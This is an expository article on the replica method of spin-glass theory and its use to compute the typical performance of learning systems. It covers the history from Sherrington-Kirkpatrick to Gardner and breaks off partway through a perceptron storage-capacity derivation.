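# The replica method: computing the typical performance of learning systems with spin-glass theory

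## Learning as a statistical system with random data

The replica method is a technique from statistical physics for calculating how large systems with randomness typically behave. Physicists devised it in the 1970s for magnets whose atoms interact at random strengths. In machine learning, the randomness lies in the training examples, and researchers use the method to predict, for example, how many examples a network can memorise or how quickly its error rate on new inputs falls as the training set grows. The predictions apply to networks with many weights (adjustable numbers) and many examples. The method is not rigorous, because one step extends a formula from whole numbers to zero without a general guarantee that this is valid, but mathematicians have since proved many of its results by other means.

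Classical learning theory often gives only bounds on these quantities, whereas the replica method can give sharp values, as *Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models* (2025) points out. These values are "typical", which the review *Neural Networks* defines as meaning that the vast majority of possible training sets are likely to share them. However, the theorist has to specify exactly where the data come from, usually a simple random source.

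### A teacher, a student and a training set

A learner has $N$ weights, collected in a vector $w$. The standard example is the perceptron, which takes an input $x$ with $N$ components and outputs $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its training set $D$ consists of $P$ inputs with their correct outputs, called labels.

In the teacher-student setting, the inputs are random and a fixed rule, the teacher, labels them. The teacher is often a second network with its own weights $w^*$. The learner, or student, sees the inputs and labels but never $w^*$. Engel and Van den Broeck, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, define two error rates for this setting. The training error is the fraction of training examples that the student gets wrong, and the generalisation error (or test error) is the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new random input. In the storage setting,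 the labels are coin flips unrelated to the inputs, so there is no rule to find and the only question is whether any weights reproduce all $P$ labels.

Engel and Van den Broeck illustrate learning from a teacher with a perceptron that has to decide which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. It has 20 inputs, one per digit, and can solve the task perfectly with weights that are powers of two, positive for one number and negative for the other. They trained the perceptron on random examples until it made no training errors, tested it on all $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible inputs, and averaged the results over 1,000 random training sets. With no examples the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. After a few hundred examples it is already small, although the perceptron has been trained on well under a thousandth of the possible inputs. The theory aims to calculate this kind of curve,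 error against number of examples, without running the simulation.

### The loss as an energy

Training usually means lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the weights fit the data. Statistical physics enters when the total training loss plays the part of an energy,

$$E(w; D) = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \ell(w; x^\mu, y^\mu),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Instead of looking for a single best $w$, one considers a probability distribution over all of them, the Gibbs distribution:

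$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{e^{-\beta E(w;D)}}{Z(D)}, \qquad Z(D) = \int dw\, e^{-\beta E(w;D)}.$$

The normalising constant $Z$ is the partition function, and $\beta = 1/T$ is the inverse of the temperature $T$. The integral covers all the weights the model allows. In *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), for instance, the weights lie on a sphere and the energy is the average loss per example. If the weights are discrete, a sum replaces the integral.

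One reason to use the Gibbs distribution is that it has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given average energy, so it builds in no further assumptions, as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) explains. Another is that noisy training can produce it. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) assumes stochastic training that leads to a Gibbs distribution of networks. Practical algorithms need not sample weights this way. For perceptrons in which each weight is $+1$ or $-1$, Scardecchia notes that several successful algorithms find solutions that generalise better than the typical solution under the Gibbs distribution. A calculation based on $Z$ describes the whole population of good weights, but a particular algorithm may favour unusual members of that population.

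The temperature sets how strongly the distribution prefers a good fit. Suppose there are only three possible weight settings, which make 0, 1 and 2 training errors, and let the energy be the number of errors. At $\beta = 0$ each has probability one third. At $\beta = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at $\beta = 5$ the perfect setting already has more than 0.99. In general, differentiating $\log Z$ gives the average energy,

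$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta} \log Z = \langle E \rangle,$$

with angle brackets for an average over the Gibbs distribution, and as $\beta \to \infty$ this tends to the smallest energy that any $w$ can reach. So zero temperature recovers ordinary loss minimisation. When the energy counts errors and some weights make none, $Z$ at zero temperature is simply the volume (or the number) of weight settings that fit every example.

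Bayesian inference is another case of the same formula. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each $w$ after seeing the data, as the prior probability of $w$ times the likelihood of the data, divided by a constant called the evidence. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2022), in *Statistical Physics Methods in Optimization and Machine Learning*, point out that this is a Gibbs distribution with $\beta = 1$ and

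$$E(w; D) = -\log\big[P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\big],$$

and that $Z$ is then the evidence. If the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, for example, minus the log-likelihood is half the squared error divided by $\sigma^2$, up to a constant. Half the squared error at temperature $\sigma^2$, together with a prior, therefore gives the posterior, while the same loss at temperature zero gives least squares. Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, uses this to treat Bayesian estimation and loss minimisation in one calculation.

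The central quantity from here on is the free entropy, $\frac{1}{N}\log Z$. (Physicists more often use the free energy, which is the free entropy times $-T$.) It matters because other averages follow from it by differentiation. To get the average of any quantity $O(w)$, add a small term to the exponent:

$$Z(J) = \int dw\, e^{-\beta E(w;D) + J\,O(w)}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial J}\log Z(J)\Big|_{J=0} = \langle O \rangle.$$

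*Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, by Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, presents this as the general way to get a prediction from $\log Z$. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) applies it with the test error as $O$. It adds the test error to the energy with a coefficient $h$, then obtains the training and test errors as derivatives of a single free energy in the zero-temperature limit.

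### Almost every training set

The calculation treats two sources of randomness differently. The weights vary according to the Gibbs distribution, while the training set is random but stays fixed as the weights adapt to it. Physicists call this frozen randomness quenched disorder. *Replica method for computational problems with randomness*, by Steinberg, Adomaityte and colleagues, describes the disorder in a magnet as the set of interaction strengths between the atoms' magnetic moments (spins), which flip much faster than the atoms move.

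A prediction that depended on every detail of the training set would be of little use, so we let $N$ and $P$ both grow while the load $\alpha = P/N$, the number of examples per weight, stays fixed. The number of possible weight settings grows exponentially with $N$, and each example reduces it by some factor, so $P$ examples reduce it exponentially in $P$. If $P$ grew much more slowly than $N$, the data would have almost no effect, and if it grew much faster, the data would outweigh everything else.

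In this limit many quantities take nearly the same value for almost every training set. Such quantities are self-averaging. The fraction of heads in a long run of coin tosses is a familiar example, and for the free entropy the argument is only a little longer. Krzakala and Zdeborová give it for a model magnet with $N$ spins, each $+1$ or $-1$, which tend to align with one another and with random local fields of variance $\Delta$. Changing one field changes $\frac{1}{N}\log Z$ at a rate of at most $\beta/N$. For Gaussian fields, a standard inequality bounds the variance by $\Delta$ times the sum of the squares of these $N$ rates, so that

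$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\log Z\Big] \le \frac{\Delta \beta^2}{N}.$$

The same reasoning works for a learner whose loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Swapping one training example for another then changes $\log Z$ by at most $\beta$. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of a function of independent variables by half the sum of the mean squared changes that such swaps produce, which here gives at most $\alpha\beta^2/(2N)$ for the variance of the free entropy. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and 10,000 weights, the standard deviation from one training set to another is at most 0.01. (The bound grows with $\beta$, so it is no help at zero temperature, where one needs a different argument.)

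### Overlaps

Even for a typical training set, $w$ is a list of $N$ numbers, and nobody wants to predict them all. Fortunately the error depends on very few combinations of them. Suppose that student and teacher are both perceptrons with weight vectors of squared length $N$, and that the input components are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The input affects the two outputs only through

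$$\lambda = \frac{w \cdot x}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \nu = \frac{w^* \cdot x}{\sqrt N}.$$

The variables $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their covariance is $R = \frac{1}{N}\, w \cdot w^*$. So $R$ alone determines how often their signs differ. The two perceptrons disagree on inputs that fall between their dividing planes, which happens with probability $\arccos(R)/\pi$, the angle between the weight vectors divided by $\pi$. At $R = 0$ the student does no better than chance and the error is 0.5. At $R = 0.9$ the error is about 0.14, and at $R = 1$ it is zero.

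A normalised inner product like $R$ is called an overlap. It is also an order parameter, one of the few numbers that determine the behaviour of the whole system (Loureiro notes that statisticians would call it a "summary statistic"). Another useful overlap compares two students, $q = \frac{1}{N}\, w^1 \cdot w^2$, where $w^1$ and $w^2$ are independent samples from the same Gibbs distribution, with the same training set. If $q$ is close to 1, the data largely determine the weights, whereas if it is close to 0, very different weights fit about equally well. Unlike $R$, $q$ is defined even when there is no teacher, as in the storage setting or in a magnet whose lowest-energy state is unknown.

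### Why the logarithm has to come first

Since the free entropy is self-averaging, its average over training sets describes a typical training set. Physicists call this the quenched average, $\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\log Z$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the disorder. The annealed average, $\frac{1}{N}\log \mathbb{E} Z$, averages $Z$ before taking the logarithm and is far easier to compute. But because $Z$ is exponentially large in $N$, a few rare training sets can dominate $\mathbb{E} Z$.

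An artificial example makes this plain. Let $Z = e^{N}$ with probability $1 - e^{-N}$, and $Z = e^{3N}$ otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\log Z = (1 - e^{-N})\cdot 1 + e^{-N}\cdot 3 = 1 + 2e^{-N} \;\longrightarrow\; 1,$$

which is the value that practically every draw has. But

$$\mathbb{E} Z = (1 - e^{-N})\,e^{N} + e^{-N}\,e^{3N} = e^{N} - 1 + e^{2N},$$

so $\frac{1}{N}\log \mathbb{E} Z$ tends to 2. Already at $N = 20$ the exceptional outcome turns up about once in 485 million draws, and it still accounts for nearly all of the average. The annealed answer of 2 does not even describe the exceptional draws, for which the free entropy is 3.

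The average can differ greatly from the typical value even without a contrived rare event. Bordelon and colleagues consider $Y = 2^X$, where $X$ is the number of heads in $N$ fair coin tosses. The average of $Y$ is $(3/2)^N$, but a typical $X$ is close to $N/2$, so a typical $Y$ is roughly $2^{N/2}$, or about $1.41^N$. For 100 tosses, the average is about 360 times the value at exactly 50 heads, and this ratio grows exponentially with $N$.

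The annealed average never underestimates the free entropy, because the logarithm is concave and Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}\log Z \le \log \mathbb{E} Z$. Intuitively, averaging $Z$ effectively lets the training set adjust along with the weights, in favour of examples that happen to be easy to fit. The annealed average can still be a useful approximation, and Seung and colleagues study it as one, alongside the high-temperature limit. Engel and Van den Broeck plot the annealed and quenched predictions next to their simulation of the number-ranking perceptron, and describe the annealed prediction as approximate and the quenched one as exact.

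### The replica identity

That leaves the problem of averaging a logarithm. The replica method starts from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\log Z = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E} Z^n - 1}{n}.$$

For small $n$, $Z^n = e^{n \log Z} = 1 + n\log Z + O(n^2)$. Averaging both sides, subtracting 1, dividing by $n$ and letting $n$ go to 0 gives $\mathbb{E}\log Z = \lim_{n\to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E} Z^n - 1}{n}$. An equivalent and often more convenient form is $\mathbb{E}\log Z = \lim_{n\to 0} \frac{1}{n}\log \mathbb{E} Z^n$.

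At first sight this is no progress, since the average of $Z^{0.01}$ is no easier than the average of $\log Z$. But when $n$ is a whole number, $Z^n$ is a product of $n$ copies of the same integral. One can write it as a single integral over $n$ weight vectors $w^1, \dots, w^n$, and then average over the data before integrating over the weights. If the examples are independent, the result is

$$\mathbb{E} Z^n = \int dw^1 \cdots dw^n \left[\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\; e^{-\beta \sum_{a=1}^{n} \ell(w^a; x, y)}\right]^P.$$

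The average inside the brackets involves only one example and is often manageable to calculate. The identity therefore replaces an average that nobody knows how to compute with one that is feasible at $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, provided the resulting formula still makes sense as $n$ goes to zero.

The $n$ copies are the replicas. Before the average, they are independent learners with the same training set. Averaging removes the training set from the formula and makes the replicas depend on one another, because the bracket does not split into a separate factor for each. Steinberg and colleagues explain this dependence in terms of the energy landscape. If the energy has one deep valley, all the replicas end up in it and resemble each other closely. Since the valley no longer appears in the averaged formula, this resemblance looks like a strong attraction between them. If the landscape is flat, the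 replicas spread out freely and hardly interact.

The example with two outcomes shows why the condition about shrinking $n$ is needed. For every whole number $n \ge 1$, the exceptional outcome dominates and $\frac{1}{N}\log\mathbb{E} Z^n$ tends to $3n - 1$. Below $n = 1/2$, the common outcome dominates and the limit is $n$, which gives the correct answer of 1 after division by $n$. Extending $3n - 1$ from the whole numbers down to zero would give $-1$ instead of the true value 0, and the result after division by $n$ would diverge as $n \to 0$.

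## How the replica trick entered physics

The identity behind the replica method is older than its use in physics. The mathematician G. H. Hardy included it in his work on inequalities in 1928 as a result of Frigyes Riesz, and the name "Riesz equality" survives in *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013). In its original form it is a statement about means. For a positive random quantity $Z$, average $Z^n$ and take the $n$-th root. This gives the ordinary mean at $n = 1$ and tends to the geometric mean as $n$ shrinks:

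$$\big(\mathbb{E} Z^n\big)^{1/n} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{\mathbb{E}\log Z} \qquad (n \to 0).$$

For example, if $Z$ is 1 or 4 with equal probability, the result is 2.5 at $n = 1$, 2.25 at $n = 1/2$, about 2.05 at $n = 0.1$ and 2 in the limit. This calculation is sound because $n$ is a real number throughout. Physicists later introduced the doubtful step of extending a formula from whole-number $n$ to real $n$.

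### Impurities, chains and rubber

Physicists needed the average of a logarithm to describe impure materials. In 1959 Robert Brout studied ferromagnets in which magnetic atoms occupy a random subset of the available sites. He argued that because these atoms stay in place in a solid, the quantity to average is $\log Z$, not $Z$. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Parisi (2023) also credits Brout with the first use of replicas, although historical accounts differ.

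Around 1970 three people used the trick, apparently independently. Mark Kac applied it to the vibrations of a chain with random masses, Sam Edwards to rubber, and Shang-keng Ma to an electron in a random potential. In rubber, chemical links join long molecules at random places. The molecules keep wriggling while the links stay fixed, so the links are quenched disorder. The trick also works for Kac's problem because the spectrum of vibration frequencies follows from the logarithm of a determinant, and a determinant to the power $-1/2$ is a Gaussian integral, which can serve as $Z$. Later writers disagree about who used the trick first. *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* credits Kac, in a 1968 seminar in Trondheim, while *The full replica symmetry breaking solution in mean-field spin glass models* (2019) credits Edwards and Philip Anderson, whose joint paper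 appeared only in 1975.

Physicists were also extending formulas beyond the whole numbers in other areas at the time. Parisi mentions several examples, including quantum field theory in a non-integer number of dimensions and Pierre-Gilles de Gennes's 1972 theory of polymers, which treated them as magnets whose spins have zero components. The step was also fairly safe in the early replica calculations that Parisi describes. Brout expanded his answer in powers of the interaction, and each term was a polynomial in $n$, which fixed its value at zero. He could have obtained the same results without replicas, but with more work. Physicists no longer had this safeguard when they used replicas to study spin glasses.

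### Spin glasses and frozen disorder

A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms push one another's spins in conflicting directions. Typical examples are gold containing a few per cent of iron, and copper containing a little manganese. In an ordinary ferromagnet, neighbouring spins lower their energy by pointing the same way. In these alloys, the surrounding metal carries the interaction between the magnetic atoms, and its sign depends on the distance between them. Since the atoms sit at random positions, some pairs have lower energy when their spins align and others when their spins point in opposite directions.

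Suppose three spins, A, B and C, can each point up or down. Their energy is lower when A and B align, when B and C align, and when A and C point in opposite directions. None of the eight possible arrangements meets all three conditions, which physicists call frustration. A large frustrated sample has many different compromises with similar energies.

In the early 1970s, experiments on gold-iron alloys found a sharp peak in the magnetic susceptibility, which measures how strongly a material responds to a small magnetic field. The peak suggested a phase transition, but the material had no overall magnetisation below the peak temperature. It also responded extremely slowly to changes, like a glass. Kirkpatrick (2014), in *Spin Glasses and Frustration*, reports that accounts differ on whether the name "spin glass" came from Anderson or Brian Coles.

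Anderson gave the problem to Edwards. In *Philip W. Anderson*, an interview by Coleman, Chandra and Sondhi (2002), he recalls telling Edwards that there was a phase transition to explain, and that Edwards already had a method in reserve, which turned out to be the replica method. In the simplest version of their model, the spins $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ sit on a lattice, and the energy is

$$E(\sigma) = -\sum_{\langle ij\rangle} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j,$$

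where the sum covers neighbouring pairs. The couplings $J_{ij}$ are random, positive for pairs that prefer to align and negative for pairs that prefer to oppose each other. These couplings are the disorder, and Edwards and Anderson used replicas to average $\log Z$ over them. Kirkpatrick quotes Anderson's later description of the method as "a mathematical trick so hoary that its origins are lost in history".

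They also needed a new order parameter. The usual one for a magnet is the magnetisation, the average of all the spins, but in a spin glass roughly as many spins freeze pointing up as pointing down. Edwards and Anderson took the thermal average of each spin, $m_i = \langle \sigma_i \rangle$, and squared it before averaging over the sample:

$$q_{\rm EA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i^2.$$

If a spin flips freely, $m_i = 0$. If it points up 90% of the time, $m_i = 0.8$, and if it points down 90% of the time, $m_i = -0.8$. A sample with equal numbers of these two biased kinds has zero magnetisation but $q_{\rm EA} = 0.64$. (Reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so over an infinitely long time each $m_i$ would average to zero even in the frozen state. The definition refers to times too short for the whole sample to reverse.)

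This order parameter is an overlap between replicas. Two copies of the magnet with the same couplings, frozen in the same state, have thermal fluctuations that are independent given the couplings. The thermal average of $\sigma_i^1\sigma_i^2$ is therefore $m_i^2$, and averaging this over the spins gives $q_{\rm EA}$. A positive value means the two copies resemble each other even though neither has a visible pattern.

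### Every spin coupled to every other

The lattice model was still too hard to solve exactly. Edwards and Anderson used mean-field theory, an approximation that replaces the influence of a spin's neighbours by an average effect. David Sherrington, a former student of Edwards, proposed changing the model so that mean-field theory would become exact, by letting every spin interact with every other. He worked on it with Scott Kirkpatrick at IBM in the summer of 1975, and they published it as *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975). The full Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model allows an external field and a bias towards ferromagnetic alignment. Without these, its energy is

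$$E(\sigma) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j,$$

with independent Gaussian couplings of mean 0 and variance $1/N$. Each spin feels $N - 1$ others, and this variance keeps their combined influence of order 1 as $N$ grows.

For whole $n$, the average over the couplings is an ordinary Gaussian integral. Up to a factor that does not matter for large $N$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E} Z^n = \sum_{\sigma^1,\dots,\sigma^n} \exp\left\{N\left[\frac{n\beta^2}{4} + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a<b} q_{ab}^2\right]\right\}, \qquad q_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^a\sigma_i^b.$$

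The exponent depends on the spins only through the overlaps $q_{ab}$ between replicas. When $N$ is large, one set of overlaps dominates the sum. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that in this set all pairs of replicas have the same overlap $q$, an assumption called replica symmetry. This seemed the obvious choice because the numbering of the replicas is arbitrary, as Parisi explains, and only equal overlaps stay the same under every renumbering.

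With this assumption, taking $n$ to zero gives the free entropy

$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbb{E}\log Z = \frac{\beta^2(1-q)^2}{4} + \mathbb{E}_z \log\big[2\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\, z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The overlap has to make this expression stationary, which leads to

$$q = \mathbb{E}_z \tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\, z).$$

One can also understand this equation without replicas. A single spin in a field $h$ has thermal average $\tanh(\beta h)$. In the SK model, the field on spin $i$ from all the others, computed with spin $i$ removed, is a sum of many small random terms $J_{ij}m_j$, so it is Gaussian with variance $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j m_j^2 = q$. The average of $\tanh^2(\beta h)$ over all the spins must also equal $q$.

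The value $q = 0$ always solves the equation. For small $q$ the right-hand side is approximately $\beta^2 q - 2\beta^4q^2$, so a second, positive solution appears when the temperature falls below 1 ($\beta > 1$). Just below this transition $q$ is about $1 - T$, and it rises to 1 at zero temperature, where every spin is frozen. The theory gives the susceptibility as $\beta(1-q)$, and the positive solution reproduces its kink. On cooling, the susceptibility grows as $1/T$ until it reaches 1 at the transition, then falls slowly to about 0.80 at zero temperature. Kirkpatrick recalls that the predicted curves resembled much of the experimental data.

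### A negative entropy

At low temperatures, however, the solution was impossible. To see why, suppose that a magnet has $K$ arrangements with the lowest possible energy, $Ne_0$. Close to zero temperature these dominate the partition function, so $Z \approx K e^{-\beta N e_0}$ and

$$\frac{1}{N}\log Z \approx -\beta e_0 + \frac{1}{N}\log K.$$

The last term is the entropy per spin, and it cannot be negative, because there is at least one lowest-energy arrangement. In the SK solution, $1 - q$ is approximately $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,T$ at low temperature. Substituting this into the free entropy gives

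$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbb{E}\log Z \approx \beta\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} - \frac{1}{2\pi}.$$

The energy per spin is therefore $-\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $-0.80$, and the entropy per spin is $-1/(2\pi)$, or about $-0.16$, the value that *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass model in the presence of a random field* (2014) also reports. Taken literally, a magnet with 100 spins would have about a ten-millionth of a lowest-energy arrangement. (For continuous variables a negative entropy is no contradiction, since $Z$ then measures a volume, which can be smaller than 1. For spins with two values, it means that something has gone wrong.)

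Sherrington and Kirkpatrick knew about the negative entropy when they published. Anderson thought Kirkpatrick had pointed it out to Sherrington. According to *Spin Glasses*, an earlier draft had "Exactly Solvable" in its title, and they acknowledged the problem in the published paper. The abstract does not mention it, and Kirkpatrick calls the abstract "very understated". The energy looked plausible at first, but he says it took two years of computer simulations to show that it was about 0.03 too low. *Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* (2023) adds that the simulations also disagreed with the other predictions in the temperature range where the entropy was negative.

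One obvious possible cause of the problem was the continuation to $n = 0$. Another was that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had taken $N$ to infinity before taking $n$ to zero, the reverse of what the identity requires. David Thouless, who refereed the paper, instead suspected the assumption that all overlaps are equal. Others distrusted replicas altogether. Kirkpatrick describes a 1976 workshop in Aspen whose main aim was to solve such models without them. The workshop led Thouless, Anderson and Richard Palmer to equations for the individual $m_i$ with different low-temperature behaviour. Thouless and Jairo de Almeida confirmed his suspicion about the overlaps by analysing the stability of the SK solution, and in 1979 Parisi found a way to let the overlaps differ.

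### From magnets to networks

By then there was a well-developed theory of systems with many units and random, conflicting interactions, and John Hopfield used its ideas in 1982 to build a model of memory. His network consists of $N$ neurons, each either active ($\sigma_i = +1$) or inactive ($\sigma_i = -1$), and it has the same energy function as the SK model. The difference is in the couplings. To store $P$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^P$, each a list of $N$ values $\pm 1$, Hopfield set

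$$J_{ij} = \frac{\xi_i^1\,\xi_j^1 + \xi_i^2\,\xi_j^2 + \dots + \xi_i^P\,\xi_j^P}{N}.$$

Each stored pattern makes the coupling between neurons $i$ and $j$ more positive if they agree in that pattern and more negative if they differ. The network starts from a damaged version of a pattern and updates one neuron at a time so that the energy never increases. If recall succeeds, it ends at or near the complete pattern. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) compares this to rolling downhill, with the memories at the bottoms of the slopes.

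When the network stores many random patterns, they contribute conflicting signs to each coupling, and the network becomes frustrated like a spin glass. Each $J_{ij}$ is a sum of $P$ random signs divided by $N$, so it has mean 0 and variance $P/N^2 = \alpha/N$. At a load of $\alpha = 1$ this equals the variance in the SK model, although Hopfield's couplings are not independent, since they all come from the same patterns. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used spin-glass theory to work out how the network behaves, treating the neurons as the variables and the stored patterns as the disorder.

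Hopfield's rule is only one way to choose the couplings, and another might store more patterns. Elizabeth Gardner (1988) therefore treated the couplings as the variables and kept the patterns as the disorder. Her partition function, the zero-temperature $Z$ of the storage setting, counts every choice of couplings that stores the patterns, whatever rule might have produced it. The replica method gives the typical size of $Z$.

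## The calculation step by step for a perceptron

Gardner's question was about a whole network, but it reduces to a question about a single neuron. In Hopfield's model, a stored pattern $\xi$ is stable if every neuron already has the value that its inputs would give it:

$$\xi_i = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\,\xi_j\Big) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Each of these conditions involves only one row of the coupling matrix, which contains the weights coming into neuron $i$. *Neural Networks* explains that the rows can therefore be treated separately, provided that $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are allowed to differ (Hopfield's rule makes them equal). Each neuron is then a perceptron that has to give the right output for each of $P$ inputs. This is the storage setting because the patterns are random.

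This section calculates how many randomly labelled patterns a perceptron with $N$ weights can classify correctly. It is a good first replica calculation because each step takes only a few lines and we can check the answer another way. In *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) divide such calculations into four stages: average over the data, introduce the overlaps, find the overlaps that dominate for large $N$, and guess their form so that $n$ can go to zero.

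### The volume of solutions

Let each input $x^\mu$ have $N$ independent Gaussian components with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each label $y^\mu$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The length of $w$ has no effect on the sign of $w \cdot x$, so we can fix it by requiring $|w|^2 = N$. The possible weight vectors then form a sphere of radius $\sqrt N$. For each pattern, define the stability

$$\Delta^\mu = \frac{y^\mu\, w \cdot x^\mu}{\sqrt N}.$$

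A pattern's stability is positive if the perceptron classifies the pattern correctly, and its size is the distance from the pattern to the dividing plane. Gardner required every stability to be at least $\kappa$, the margin. With $\kappa = 0$, the perceptron only has to classify every pattern correctly. A positive margin also keeps the classifications correct when the inputs are slightly noisy. For a randomly chosen $w$, each stability is close to a Gaussian variable with variance 1, so $\kappa = 1$ is a fairly strict requirement that only about 16% of patterns meet.

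The partition function is

$$Z = \int d\mu(w) \prod_{\mu=1}^{P} \Theta(\Delta^\mu - \kappa),$$

where $d\mu(w)$ is the uniform probability distribution on the sphere, and the step function $\Theta$ is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 if $w$ satisfies all $P$ constraints and 0 if it violates any of them. So $Z$ is the fraction of the sphere that solves the problem, often called the Gardner volume. (Some authors leave out the normalisation and use the area itself, which adds a constant to the free entropy.)

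With no patterns, $Z = 1$. At $\kappa = 0$, each pattern rules out a randomly oriented half of the sphere. Lucibello and Malatesta point out that an intersection of half-spheres is convex. The shortest path on the sphere between two solutions therefore consists entirely of solutions, which makes it relatively easy for an algorithm to find one. According to *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989), good algorithms can reach the capacity in this case.

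The average of $Z$ takes one line. Write $H(u)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $u$. For any fixed $w$, each constraint holds with probability $H(\kappa)$, and the patterns are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E} Z = H(\kappa)^P, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\log \mathbb{E} Z = \alpha \log H(\kappa).$$

At $\kappa = 0$ this annealed free entropy is $-\alpha \log 2$. It is finite for any number of patterns, so we can't find the capacity from it. For that we need the average of $\log Z$, which we compute with replicas.

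### Averaging over the patterns

For a whole number $n$, the power $Z^n$ is an integral over $n$ weight vectors that all have to satisfy the same $P$ constraints:

$$Z^n = \int \prod_{a=1}^{n} d\mu(w^a) \prod_{\mu=1}^{P}\prod_{a=1}^{n} \Theta\Big(\frac{y^\mu\, w^a \cdot x^\mu}{\sqrt N} - \kappa\Big).$$

The pattern and its label enter the calculation only through the product $z^\mu = y^\mu x^\mu$. Changing the sign of a Gaussian vector at random leaves its distribution unchanged, so $z^\mu$ is also a vector of standard Gaussians and we can drop the labels.

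Now hold the weight vectors fixed and average over one pattern $z$. It enters only through the $n$ numbers

$$\lambda_a = \frac{w^a \cdot z}{\sqrt N}, \qquad a = 1, \dots, n.$$

These are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, and their covariances are the overlaps,

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_a\lambda_b] = Q_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\, w^a \cdot w^b, \qquad Q_{aa} = 1.$$

The average over the pattern is the probability that all $n$ of these variables exceed $\kappa$. Call it $p(Q)$. Since the $P$ patterns are independent,

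$$\mathbb{E} Z^n = \int \prod_{a=1}^{n} d\mu(w^a)\; p(Q)^P.$$

The calculation so far is exact for any $N$ and any whole $n$. If the input components are $\pm 1$ instead, the formula holds only approximately for large $N$, because each $\lambda_a$ is then a sum of many small independent terms. Lucibello and Malatesta note that only the mean and variance of the input components matter in this limit.

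Two replicas at $\kappa = 0$ show how the average makes the replicas depend on each other. Two perceptrons with overlap $q$ disagree on a random input with probability $\arccos(q)/\pi$. They agree otherwise, and half of the time that they agree, both are right. So

$$p = \frac12 - \frac{\arccos q}{2\pi}.$$

This probability is $1/4$ if the two weight vectors are unrelated and $1/2$ if they are identical. With $P$ patterns it is raised to the power $P$, so the average gives much more weight to pairs of similar solutions.

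### Entropic and energetic terms

The integrand depends on the weights only through their overlaps, so we can integrate over the overlaps instead of the $nN$ weights. To do this, we need to know how many sets of weight vectors have each overlap matrix $Q$.

For two replicas this is simple geometry. Fix $w^1$. The vectors $w^2$ at an angle $\theta$ to it form a smaller sphere with one dimension fewer and a radius proportional to $\sin\theta$, in the same way that the points at a given latitude form a circle. The area of this smaller sphere is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{N-2}$. Since $q = \cos\theta$, it behaves for large $N$ as

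$$(1-q^2)^{N/2} = \exp\Big\{N\cdot\tfrac12\log(1-q^2)\Big\}.$$

Nearly all pairs of vectors on a high-dimensional sphere are therefore almost perpendicular. For $n$ replicas, the quantity $1 - q^2$ becomes the determinant of the overlap matrix. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*, give the volume as proportional to $(\det Q)^{(N-n-1)/2}$. The average is then, to leading order in the exponent,

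$$\mathbb{E} Z^n \approx \int dQ\; \exp\Big\{N\Big[\tfrac12 \log\det Q + \alpha \log p(Q)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Physicists call $\frac12\log\det Q$ the entropic term, since it measures how many sets of weight vectors have the overlaps $Q$. Its maximum is 0, which it reaches when all the replicas are perpendicular. Steinberg and colleagues remark that one could have guessed its form, because it is the entropy of a Gaussian distribution with covariance $Q$, up to a constant. The energetic term, $\alpha \log p(Q)$, measures how likely replicas with these overlaps are to satisfy the constraints, and it is larger when the replicas are similar.

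This division is useful because the entropic term does not depend on the task. For example, Benatti and colleagues replace the perceptron's sign function with the sign of a sine wave, so that its output flips back and forth as $w \cdot x$ increases. This changes only the energetic term. They find that the capacity can grow without limit as the wave oscillates faster. Restricting the weights to $\pm 1$, on the other hand, changes only the entropic term.

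For such weights there is no simple geometric formula, and the usual derivation takes a longer route. It inserts a delta function for each overlap, to enforce its definition, and writes it as a Fourier integral,

$$\delta(s) = \int \frac{dk}{2\pi}\, e^{iks}.$$

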